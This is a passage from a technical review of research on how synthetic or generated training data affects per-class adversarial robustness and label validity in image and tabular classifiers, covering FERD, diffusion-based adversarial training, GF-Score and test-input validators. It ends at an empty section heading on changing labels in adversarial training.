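On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes remained very low under AutoAttack. FERD scored 1.7% on these classes with ResNet-18, the same as the best rival, and 2.3% with MobileNet-V2, compared with the best rival's 1.7%. The ResNet-18 figure in the preprint was 4.4%. FERD's average robust accuracy was higher than the best rival's by 0.8 points with ResNet-18 and 1.9 points with MobileNet-V2. On Tiny-ImageNet, every method scored zero on the weakest tenth of the 200 classes under AutoAttack.

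The abstract of the conference paper claims that FERD has the best (lowest) NSD under every attack, but DERD, another data-free method, had a slightly lower value on Tiny-ImageNet under PGD (0.779 against 0.783). The preprint of *FERD* had more exceptions. Under CW, DeepInv had a lower NSD than FERD with MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10 (0.157 against 0.178) and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (0.445 against 0.478). FERD also tied with DFHL under PGD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. DeepInv's weakest class on CIFAR-10 scored 28.1%, compared with 31.9% for FERD's, so its lower NSD there is no reason to prefer it.

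### Even against targeted allocation

FERD and DFHL differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether targeting helped. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every part of FERD except the unequal shares. This network is the even-allocation control that was missing from the UnbiasedNets study. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Measure | Preprint: targeted | Preprint: even | Conference: targeted | Conference: even |
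|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, worst class | 38.6 | 34.6 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Under attack, average | 55.10 | 54.38 | 42.24 | 42.54 |
| Clean, worst class | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| Clean, average | 79.86 | 80.47 | 79.26 | 79.53 |

Targeting raised worst-class robust accuracy by 4.0 points in the preprint and 3.6 in the conference version, and worst-class clean accuracy by 4.4 and 2.7 points. Averages changed by less than a point, whereas reweighting lowered average robust accuracy by 8.6 points in the trial by Benz and colleagues.

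The averages also show roughly how the other classes changed. In the conference figures, the class that was weakest under even allocation gained at least 3.6 points, while the ten classes together lost 3.0. The other nine must therefore have lost at least 6.6 points in total, or about 0.7 each on average. In the preprint, the ten classes together gained 7.2 points under attack. The weakest class gained at least 4.0 of these, so the others could have gained up to 0.4 each on average. On clean images, the other nine classes lost an average of at least 1.2 points in the preprint and 0.6 in the conference paper. Most of the narrowing under attack therefore seems to come from the weak class improving, with small losses elsewhere.

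The preprint probably used too weak a PGD attack to measure robustness. Its student kept 55.1% accuracy under PGD but only 39.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost 16 points. In the conference version, the gap is about 2 points. It also narrowed for the rival methods. For example, Fast's PGD average fell from 54.7% to 39.6% between versions, while its AutoAttack average stayed at 33.2%. The researchers probably strengthened PGD between versions, so the conference figures are better evidence.

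The conference paper labels those figures as AutoAttack results. The worst-class figure of 20.8% matches the AutoAttack result in the main comparison, but the average of 42.24% matches the PGD result, not the AutoAttack average of 40.12%. The estimate for the other nine classes is uncertain because it assumes that both figures come from the same attack.

Neither version reports repeated training runs. As a rough guide, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.45 points in average AutoAttack accuracy over five runs of another adversarial training method on a ResNet-18. A change of 0.3 points in the average could easily be chance. Results for a single class usually vary more. Two tables in the conference paper give different worst-class PGD accuracies, 20.4% and 23.5%, for what appears to be the same FERD student with identical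 averages, and this 3.1-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of targeting.

FERD's gain in the worst class seems to come from targeting weak classes rather than from its other parts. Allocating synthetic data evenly across classes lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 20.8% to 17.2%, below DFHL's 18.5%. Removing the constraint on non-robust features lowered it only to 19.9%, removing the modified attack lowered it to 20.0%, and removing both lowered it to 20.3%. Average accuracy stayed high with even allocation, so FERD's higher average comes from something other than targeting.

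The choice of allocation rule also seems to matter. The researchers tried four rules from an earlier distillation method by Yue and colleagues, which measure a class's weakness by the number of PGD steps needed to fool the teacher. One rule gives each class a weight of 1/κ², where κ is the average number of steps, so a class that takes 5 steps gets four times the weight of one that takes 10. With these four rules, the worst class scored between 17.1% and 18.2% under PGD, little or no better than the 17.2% for even allocation, while the softmax rule reached 20.4%. Unless these differences are mostly chance, favouring weak classes seems not to be enough by itself.

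The researchers did not train a control that reweights the loss instead of the images, so the 3.6-point gain could come entirely from the greater weight on the weak class. Targeting in FERD may also have improved the images, because a generator that makes more cats is trained more on generating cats. The ablation does not separate these two effects from each other or from the effect of having more distinct images.

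### Adding generated images to real ones

FERD's student trains only on generated images, so the result may not carry over to a network that also trains on real ones. The allocation rule sets each class's share of all the student's training data. If half the data were real and evenly divided among the classes, a 31.4% share of the generated half would give cats only 20.7% of the total. A network that already has 5,000 real cat images may also learn less from extra generated ones.

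The labels also differ from those in ordinary adversarial training, which would label an image of a cat simply "cat" even if it looked partly like a dog. A FERD student learns the teacher's full set of probabilities, which can reflect the resemblance.

Under AutoAttack, FERD's student has a lower average accuracy than the ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained on real images (40.1% against 46.4%), but a higher worst-class accuracy (20.8% against 16.8%). The comparison is uneven because FERD's student also had a teacher that had learned from real images and averaged 57.3% under AutoAttack. A direct test would add FERD's images to the real training set, once with equal shares for all classes and once with larger shares for the weak classes.

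### Generators steered by a classifier's errors

Other researchers have added generated images to real data and used a classifier to steer the generator, but mostly to improve ordinary accuracy. In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on data in which some classes had far more images than others. They then generated enough images to make the classes equal in size and trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. The first classifier's errors affected which images the generator made, but not how many it made for each class.

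The generator was a diffusion model that other people had already trained on a large collection of pictures, so it could supply information that the small classes lacked. At each denoising step, the method moves the image in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) + \omega\,\nabla_x\, \mathcal{C}(x,y)$$

The first term makes the image realistic and the second makes it fit the label y, both according to the diffusion model. The third makes the image harder for the classifier, as measured by, for example, the classifier's loss or the entropy of its prediction. A larger ω gives less typical images, but if ω is too large, the image may no longer show the intended class.

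A label alone was often too ambiguous for the generator. Given "sorrel", it drew the plant, although the dataset contained horses, and given "carpenter's plane", it drew wooden aeroplanes. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore also supplied a real image from the class, and randomly dropped parts of the image's numerical description so that the results would not all look alike.

Their tests on ImageNet-LT, an uneven subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, show the effect of each change. On the validation images, text prompts alone gave 59.5% average accuracy and 50.7% on classes with fewer than 20 real images. Adding real example images with random dropping raised these figures to 60.2% and 54.8%, and steering by entropy raised them to 65.7% and 57.7%. The entropy-guided images were also further from real ones by a standard statistical measure, so the most realistic images were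 not the most useful. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their theory of robust learning.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also used NICO++, a dataset of animals and objects in six settings, such as grass or water. They added generated images to balance the combinations of class and setting, and trained with five random seeds. Accuracy on the worst combination was 35.0% with real data only, 32.7% with unguided generated images and 49.2% with entropy guidance. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0% without guidance and 85.3% with it. Balancing therefore improved the worst combination only when the generator was guided. Part of the gain may come from the real example images given to the guided generator, because the unguided one had only text. All these figures are clean accuracy, and the study included no adversarial attacks.

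*Iterative Online Image Synthesis via Diffusion Model for Imbalanced Classification* (2024) uses the same feedback in the opposite direction. It follows the classifier's gradient to make each image more recognisable as its class, and updates this guidance as the classifier learns. This should reduce wrong labels if the classifier is accurate, but it favours images that the classifier already handles well. The paper also addresses uneven class sizes in ordinary classification, rather than adversarial attacks.

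In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on each group of images instead of steering the generator with a classifier. Each group combines a class with another attribute, such as blond hair with sex. They then generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% most similar to the class name and to the group's real images. Before fine-tuning, the model often made errors on combinations that are rare in the data. For example, when asked for a water bird on land, it often put water in the background.

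Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of these generated images and then retrained only its last layer on the real ones, so that the uneven real data could not change the features it had learned. On a bird dataset, the best of the fine-tuned generators gave 89.3% accuracy in the worst group. They measured only clean accuracy. They trace the use of generators for small classes back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2018, BAGAN used this approach to improve results on the smaller classes of uneven datasets.

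### Rare classes in adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers performance on rare classes more than ordinary training does, according to *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025). The paper's method first trains a network adversarially on a balanced dataset, then uses it as a teacher. This teacher was more robust on rare classes than networks trained on the full uneven dataset, which suggests that each class's share of the training data matters a good deal when the real data is uneven.

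*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* tested whether training on generated images improves robustness to attack. The researchers trained a diffusion model on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes, generated 100,000 images per class, and used 70% generated data in training. A ResNet-18's average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.8% to 39.5%, and its clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.6%. The gain in robustness is many times the variation between their repeated runs.

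Dividing the generated images equally among classes favours rare classes here, since a class with 1% of the real images makes up 7.3% of the mixture. This larger share probably explains only part of the gain, because both networks used a loss that already corrects for class frequency. That loss alone raised average robust accuracy from 25.8% with plain adversarial training to 31.8%. The generated images added almost 8 points more, even though their generator was trained on the same uneven data.

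The researchers also tried CUDA, which alters real images by an amount that depends on their class. It gave 31.5% robust accuracy, no better than training without it. RandAugment, which alters images at random regardless of class, gave 34.2%. The figures for both methods and for the generated images are averages over all classes, so the rare classes may have gained more or less than the common ones.

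## Measurements of robust models trained on evenly allocated generated images

When adversarial training uses generated images, it usually uses the same number for every class, whereas FERD generates more for weak classes. Large, evenly divided sets have raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points, so they are the baseline a targeted method has to beat.

### From labelling generated images to requesting a class

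Gowal and colleagues first trained a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They generated images without specifying a class, labelled them with the classifier, and continued until they had 100,000 per class. They then adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of real and generated images. This raised the average robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 60.7%. A WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, reached 66.1% after longer training on 100 million generated images.

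The classes had equal shares only according to the classifier's labels. If the classifier mistook some generated dogs for cats, the cat share contained those dogs. The classifier was 95.7% accurate on real test images. When the researchers used one that was 74.5% accurate, robust accuracy still reached 58.2%, but that figure is an average, so cats and dogs could have lost more robust accuracy than other classes.

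Adding the same number of generated images to each class also doesn't guarantee equal gains, because some generated images improve a network's robustness less than others. A million images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, raised robust accuracy only to 56.0%. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on BigGAN images alone, it withstood attacks on about 95% of new BigGAN images but only 43% of real test images. They suggest the BigGAN images lacked variety. If a generator's cats vary less than its cars, adding an equal number of each may improve robustness less for cats.

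*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that takes a class as input, so an image generated for "cat" gets that label without a classifier. With a million generated images, this gave 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% when the same type of model generated images without a class and a classifier labelled them.

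Wang and colleagues used a classifier only to filter the million-image set. For each class, they generated 500,000 images and kept the 100,000 that the classifier recognised most confidently. Filtering within each class kept the shares equal, but it may have removed the cats that look most like dogs, which are probably the ones the network most needs to learn. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) instead drew a million images at random from the unfiltered pool, to avoid a possible selection bias. For their larger sets, Wang and colleagues used every generated image and again gave each class the same number.

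### The effect of volume

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the network, a WRN-28-10, and the number of training steps the same. With generated data, each epoch used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. These are the average accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10:

| Generated images | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
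|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 91.15 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The first million images added 9 points at the best checkpoint, and the next 49 million added only 1.2. Both gains are well above the standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs with a million images. Generated images also prevented the late drop in robust accuracy that occurs when a network overfits its attacked training images.

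Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training probably contributed. The network trained on 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 14 million over 400 epochs, so it used at most 28% of the largest set. In another experiment with 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. A WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images reached 70.7%.

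Some alterations to real images may become redundant when a network also trains on a million generated images. In a test by Wang and colleagues, adding Cutout to such training changed robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.30%. FairAT uses Cutout on hard images, so its benefits may not carry over to networks trained this way, although the test did not measure robust accuracy on the worst class.

### The 2026 recipe

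Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, kept the generated images and also used the diffusion model's internal signals to guide the classifier. They add a little noise to a clean image x, giving x_t, and record the signals d(x_t) that it produces inside the diffusion model. The classifier processes the attacked image x′ and produces its own signals h(x′). A small network g translates these so that the two sets can be compared, and training minimises

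$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - 1.2\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,d(x_t)\big)$$

where L_AT is the adversarial training loss and the cosine is highest when the two sets of signals point in the same direction. This alignment adds about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10. These are the average accuracies in percent under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean, without → with alignment | Robust, without → with alignment |
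|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 → 69.95 | 36.52 → 37.43 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 → 76.86 | 54.88 → 55.53 |

The ViT networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network. The CIFAR-100 figures are below the 42.7% that Wang and colleagues had reached with 50 million images and a WRN-70-16.

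On ImageNet, the generated images raised robust accuracy more than the alignment did. Without either, the ConvNeXt-B reached 49.4%. Adding 4 million images raised this by 4.9 points, and the alignment then added 2.1. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues gained less than one point on ImageNet from 5 million images. Huang and colleagues used a newer generator and started from networks that other researchers had trained on a large image collection, so the number of images alone does not determine the gain.

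For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues used the images released by Wang and colleagues, which are evenly divided among the classes. Huang and colleagues do not state how they divided the ImageNet images, but an even split would give each of the 1,000 classes 4,000 images.

### Whether volume narrows the class gap

None of these three studies reports robust accuracy by class, so they cannot show whether more images narrow the gap. Average accuracy puts only a weak limit on the worst class. With ten classes of equal size and an average accuracy of *a*%, the worst class has an accuracy of at least (10*a* − 900)%, because the other nine cannot exceed 100%. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 study has a clean accuracy of 95.13%, so its worst class scores at least 51%. Its robust accuracy is 72.03%, which makes the bound negative, so the average does not rule out a robust accuracy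 of 0% for the worst class.

In theory, extra images may help every class without closing the gap between classes. In the earlier one-feature example, class B had more than three times the error of class A at the threshold with the lowest average error, and adding more inputs evenly across the classes did not change that.

The difficulty of the generated images may matter too. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier observation that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones. If most generated cats are easy to recognise, training on millions of them may do little to help a model classify test images of cats that resemble dogs.

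### GF-Score: a score for each class without attacks

*GF-Score*, the audit of 22 published models by Shah and colleagues, does provide figures by class. It extends an earlier measure, the GREAT Score, which uses images from a generator and needs only the classifier's output for each one. For an image x of class y, the score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y}\sigma_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

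where σ_j is the network's confidence in class j, between 0 and 1. If the confidence is 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for its nearest rival, the score is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.50. A misclassified image scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its images.

For the lower bound that g(x) is meant to certify, Shah and colleagues measure the change to an image by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) rather than by the largest change to any pixel. They summarise the class scores by the worst score, the range and the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in score between all pairs of classes divided by twice the mean score. A fourth measure, the mean score minus half the range, penalises models with uneven class scores.

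In one CIFAR-10 model trained with generated images, the automobile class scores 0.527, the cat class scores 0.166 and the mean is 0.381. The range is 0.36, so the penalised score is 0.20.

The guarantee cannot hold for every image in every network, because the formula does not account for how quickly confidence changes around x. For example, dividing all of a network's raw outputs by a constant T, called the temperature, never changes which class comes first, so an attacker needs the same change to the image as before. But if two classes have raw outputs 2 apart, the score (with a softmax) is 0.95 at T = 1 and 1.25 at T = 0.1. With a small enough T, every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, even if a tiny change would fool the network.

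Shah and colleagues choose T so that ranking models by score best matches ranking them by clean accuracy. For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, this raises the rank correlation between score and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.66 to 0.87. However, their table of class scores uses T = 1, where a confident model can outscore a more robust one. For example, one model has a mean score of 0.111 and a robust accuracy of 74.5%, while another has a mean score of 0.488 but a robust accuracy of 72.9%.

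Training choices can also lower confidence without lowering robustness. Label smoothing trains a network to be less than fully confident in the correct class, which would tend to reduce its GF-Score. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a small amount of smoothing raised robust accuracy from 62.8% to 63.4%.

### Audited models with and without generated images

Shah and colleagues did not analyse the models trained on generated images as a group, but their tables allow some comparisons between networks of the same architecture. All these models were built to resist changes of limited Euclidean length on CIFAR-10:

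| Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy (%) | Mean score | Worst class score | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 73.66 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| WRN-34-10 | 10 million generated | 77.24 | 0.232 | 0.060 (cat) | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 74.50 | 0.111 | 0.046 (dog) | 0.121 | 0.192 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 80.42 | 0.381 | 0.166 (cat) | 0.360 | 0.178 |
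| WRN-70-16 | Real, from outside CIFAR-10 | 82.32 | 0.465 | 0.283 (cat) | 0.333 | 0.135 |

For both architectures, the model trained with generated images has a higher worst-class score, but its range is about three times as wide. The Gini coefficient is higher for one architecture and slightly lower for the other. These figures are no consistent evidence that generated images make robustness more even. The wider ranges are also not good evidence that generated images make it less even. The mean score of the WRN-70-16 more than triples while its robust accuracy rises by only 6 points, so most of the increase in score probably reflects greater confidence.

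The two WRN-70-16 models trained with extra images make a closer comparison, because both come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. The model trained with real images scores higher in every class. The largest differences are for dog, 0.147, and cat, 0.117, while frog differs by only 0.011. This is consistent with new photographs supplying information about how cats and dogs differ that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 lacks. But this is a single pair of models, and according to Shah and colleagues' error bound, each class score could be off by up to 0.069 with 1,000 images per class.

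Comparisons between published models cannot isolate the effect of generated images. The two WRN-34-10 models come from different research groups. Wang and colleagues report that the WRN-70-16 without extra images was trained for 200 epochs and the one with generated images for 800. Such differences could also affect the class gap. The audit also omits the models by Wang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, so it does not cover the largest generated sets.

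### The missing experiment

The most useful next step would be to repeat the volume experiment by Wang and colleagues and report the results by class. AutoAttack already gives a result for each test image, so the only extra analysis is grouping the 10,000 images by class. Several training runs at each volume would show how much the worst class varies by chance. A million images add about 9 points on average, so 1,000 test images per class should be enough to show whether cats gain much less than other classes.

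A second set of networks could then be trained on the same number of generated images, with larger shares for weak classes. Generated images make up 70% of each batch in this recipe, so if cats made up 31.4% of them, as in FERD, cats would account for 25% of all training images instead of 10%.

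## Tests of whether generated inputs are valid and correctly labelled

"Valid" can mean that a synthetic input satisfies the rules of its domain, that it resembles real data, or that its label is correct. An input can meet any two of these conditions and still fail the third.

Suppose a hospital dataset lists each patient's highest and lowest haemoglobin level. A synthetic record with a highest level of 12.0 and a lowest level of 12.1 is impossible, even though both values are typical and the label "survived" may suit a patient with similar levels. A handwritten 5 on a grey background is possible and has the right label, but it does not resemble the digits in MNIST, which all have a black background. A generator asked for a photograph of a house number 5 may produce a convincing picture of a 1, in which case only the label is wrong.

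Rules about which values are valid matter mainly for tabular data. Any combination of pixel values from 0 to 255 is a valid image, so image studies test whether generated images resemble real ones, whether their labels are correct, or both.

### Images judged by people

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines five programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. The programs are built to test networks, not train them, but like a targeted method they focus on a network's failures. DeepXplore changes the brightness of a real image or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds slight noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal signals of a generative network. DeepJanus edits the outline of a digit stored as a vector drawing.

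Every image was supposed to show a 5 (in MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN) or a pizza (in ImageNet). Each program made 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. Two people looked at each image, out of 220 recruited online, and either chose a class or answered that the image did not belong to the dataset. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people assigned it a class, even a wrong one, and dropped images on which the two disagreed. Their definition of validity is therefore that people can recognise the image, and they measured separately whether it kept its label. These are the results in percent, with the second figure taken from the valid images only:

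| Program | MNIST: valid / label kept | SVHN: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as digits, but only 9% of those were still 5s, so about one image in twelve was usable with its intended label. DLFuzz's result on SVHN is harder to interpret because slight noise should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, and people may have misread the small, blurred photographs. Knowing how often they misread unaltered house numbers would settle this.

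All these images had already fooled an accurate classifier, which probably explains many of the wrong labels. If a network that is nearly always right classifies an image labelled 5 as another digit, the label may be wrong. An earlier study by the same researchers is consistent with this, as it found that error-causing inputs were more often invalid when the network under test was better. A targeted method that generates images until the network fails has the same problem.

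The study used only one class per dataset, so it cannot show whether wrong labels are more common in weak classes. It may also understate the problem, because it excluded images on which people disagreed, which included some of the most ambiguous ones. On SVHN, it excluded about a quarter of the images.

### Automated validators

Checking images by hand is slow, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to reject invalid ones. A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Because it is better at reconstructing images that resemble its training data, a poor reconstruction suggests that an image does not resemble that data.

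Dola and colleagues set the validator's threshold for "poor" at the value that best separated real test images from images in a different dataset. They used pictures of clothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 for SVHN. On MNIST, both error rates were below 1.5%, but telling digits from clothing is much easier than telling a valid digit from an invalid one.

They applied the validator to DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third program, DeepConcolic, using four networks for each dataset. On average it rejected 42% of the images, including all of DeepConcolic's. Many of the verdicts changed when they replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that computes the probability of an image directly. For DLFuzz on MNIST, the VAE rejected 36 to 46% of the images made for three of the networks and fewer than 1% of those for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected every image for all four. In Riccio and Tonella's study,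 whenever the people judging a DLFuzz digit agreed, they recognised it.

Dola and colleagues also used the VAE to guide the search. DeepXplore changes an image step by step to raise a score J, which rewards wrong predictions and the activation of more neurons. Their version raises

$$J(x) + \lambda\,p(x)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the VAE assigns to the image and λ sets how much this counts. The program keeps an image only if it fools the network and passes the threshold. From the same starting images, this gave 5.6 times as many accepted images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time to find one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE guided the search and judged the results, so these figures do not show that people would find the images more valid.

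Riccio and Tonella compared Dola and colleagues' validator and SelfOracle, which is also VAE-based, with human judgement. They reported a good match, with an average agreement of 78%, but this is weak evidence because people considered most of the images valid. A validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them on 96% of the MNIST images, 81% of the SVHN images and 87% of the ImageNet images. SelfOracle agreed with them on 83%, 76% and 87%, and Dola and colleagues' validator on 67%, 70% and 87%.

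The validators were also poor at finding the images that people rejected. On MNIST, both accepted all 19 of these images, while SelfOracle rejected 60 images that people had recognised and the other validator rejected 138. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including Sinvad images in which people saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on photographs as varied as ImageNet's learns to reconstruct textures and edges, whether or not they form a recognisable object.

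Neither validator checks the label. All the SVHN images from Sinvad passed both validators, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Filtering with validators like these would therefore leave most of the wrong labels in a targeted method's data.

### Generators with built-in rules

Rules are easier to enforce than resemblance or correct labels. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, first measured how often five common generators for tables break them. They used six datasets with up to 31 known rules each, all of them linear inequalities such as "the highest haemoglobin level is at least the lowest". These are the percentages of synthetic rows that broke at least one rule, for three of the datasets:

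| Generator | Phishing URLs | Intensive-care patients | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| TableGAN | 4.9 | 96.4 | 6.1 |
| CTGAN | 3.1 | 99.9 | 11.8 |
| TVAE | 3.0 | 99.9 | 3.9 |
| GOGGLE | 5.9 | 78.2 | 13.1 |

The share of rows that break at least one rule can be near 100% even when most rows break only a few. If a generator broke each of 31 independent rules 10% of the time, 96% of its rows would break at least one.

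Stoian and colleagues add a layer to the generator that repairs each row. The layer processes the features in a fixed order. For each one, it uses the rules and the values already set to find the lowest and highest values allowed, l and u, and then replaces the generated value x with

$$\min\big(\max(x,\,l),\,u\big)$$

For example, suppose the lowest haemoglobin level must be above 5 and the highest must be at least as large. If the generator produces a highest level of 7 and a lowest of 3, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3 to just above 5. If both values are 3, it raises both, because the two rules together require the highest level to be above 5 too. The feature ranges in UnbiasedNets cannot express a rule that relates two features, since they limit each feature separately.

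With the layer, no row broke a rule. To see whether the data also became more useful, Stoian and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.344 to 0.409 for GOGGLE and from 0.330 to 0.375 for TableGAN, but hardly changed for CTGAN. Adding the layer only after training, which just repairs impossible values, changed the scores by at most 0.005, so most of the benefit came from training the generator with the rules in place.

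Rows that obey every rule can still be easy to tell from real ones. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to separate synthetic rows from real ones. Even when the layer was used, the classifiers had an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

### Synthetic rows in adversarial training

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined synthetic rows with adversarial training on five datasets, covering phishing, credit, botnets, malware and intensive care. They used the same five generators and a simpler method, Cutmix, which builds a new row by taking half its features from each of two rows of the same class. Cutmix can therefore produce a row whose lowest haemoglobin level is above its highest, because the two values came from different patients. In training, they paired each batch of real rows with a synthetic batch of equal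 size. The attack combined gradient steps with a genetic search, and it succeeded only if the altered row still obeyed the rules.

Leaving out the malware data, on which the networks were already robust, there were 20 combinations of four datasets and five network designs. Adversarial training without synthetic rows was the most robust option in only four of them. But it was one of seven options, so it would come first in about three combinations by chance even if synthetic rows made no difference. Cutmix was the best in seven, more often than any generator, so the most sophisticated synthetic data was not the most useful.

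TabularBench cannot measure a class gap because it attacks only one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses. A network can therefore reach high robust accuracy by assigning nearly everything to the attacked class, and something like this happened on the phishing data. Adversarial training without synthetic rows raised a TabNet network's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its precision and recall on unattacked addresses imply that the share of legitimate addresses it labelled as phishing also rose, from about 5% to 59%. For another network, STG, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 90.0%, and the share of legitimate addresses labelled as phishing rose from about 9% to 22%.

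TabNet and STG are two of the four cases in which synthetic rows did not help. When Simonetto and colleagues added rows from CTGAN, TabNet labelled about 20% of legitimate addresses as phishing, and STG about 15%. The synthetic rows seem to have made both networks more even between classes on clean inputs, but this benefit appears as a loss of robustness on the benchmark's main measure.

### Harm to neighbouring classes

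An altered or generated input with the wrong label does the most harm to the class it actually shows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied this effect for ordinary training on ImageNet in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. They built on a 2022 study by Balestriero and colleagues, who found that strong random cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes by up to 20%.

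The usual cropping method cuts out a random part of a picture, sometimes as little as 8%, and enlarges it. A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, so the network learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the wheel class falls. The problem comes from the training data for cars, which explains why an earlier remedy by Balestriero and colleagues failed. They stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy, but those classes still got worse as the others were cropped more heavily.

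Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes to which the model wrongly assigned more and more images from other classes, and changed the cropping for those classes. This raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. All of these results are for clean accuracy, but they show a weakness in signals that count only a class's own errors. If some synthetic cat images look like dogs, adding more of them may lower accuracy on dogs. A method that measures weakness again after each round would then generate more dog images, some of which may look like cats.

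Most of the classes that cropping harmed were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine detail. Adversarial training also leaves classes like these less robust, such as cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, so a targeted method would generate the most inputs for the classes whose labels are least certain.

Some of the measured harm comes from the test labels, though, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects but have only one official label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their measurements with labels that people had reassessed, so that any plausible answer counted as correct. The average loss for the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 5% to 1%, and the number of classes that lost more than 4% fell from 83 to 37. Accuracy on barn spiders had dropped from 63% to 47% with the official labels, but with the new labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

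Other researchers have looked for alterations that treat classes more evenly. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines class bias in methods that mix two images and proposes a way to choose the least biased one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports improvements on five datasets. It measures harm by how much an alteration widens the gap between the best and worst classes, so the measure also improves if the best class gets worse.

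### Changing the labels in adversarial training

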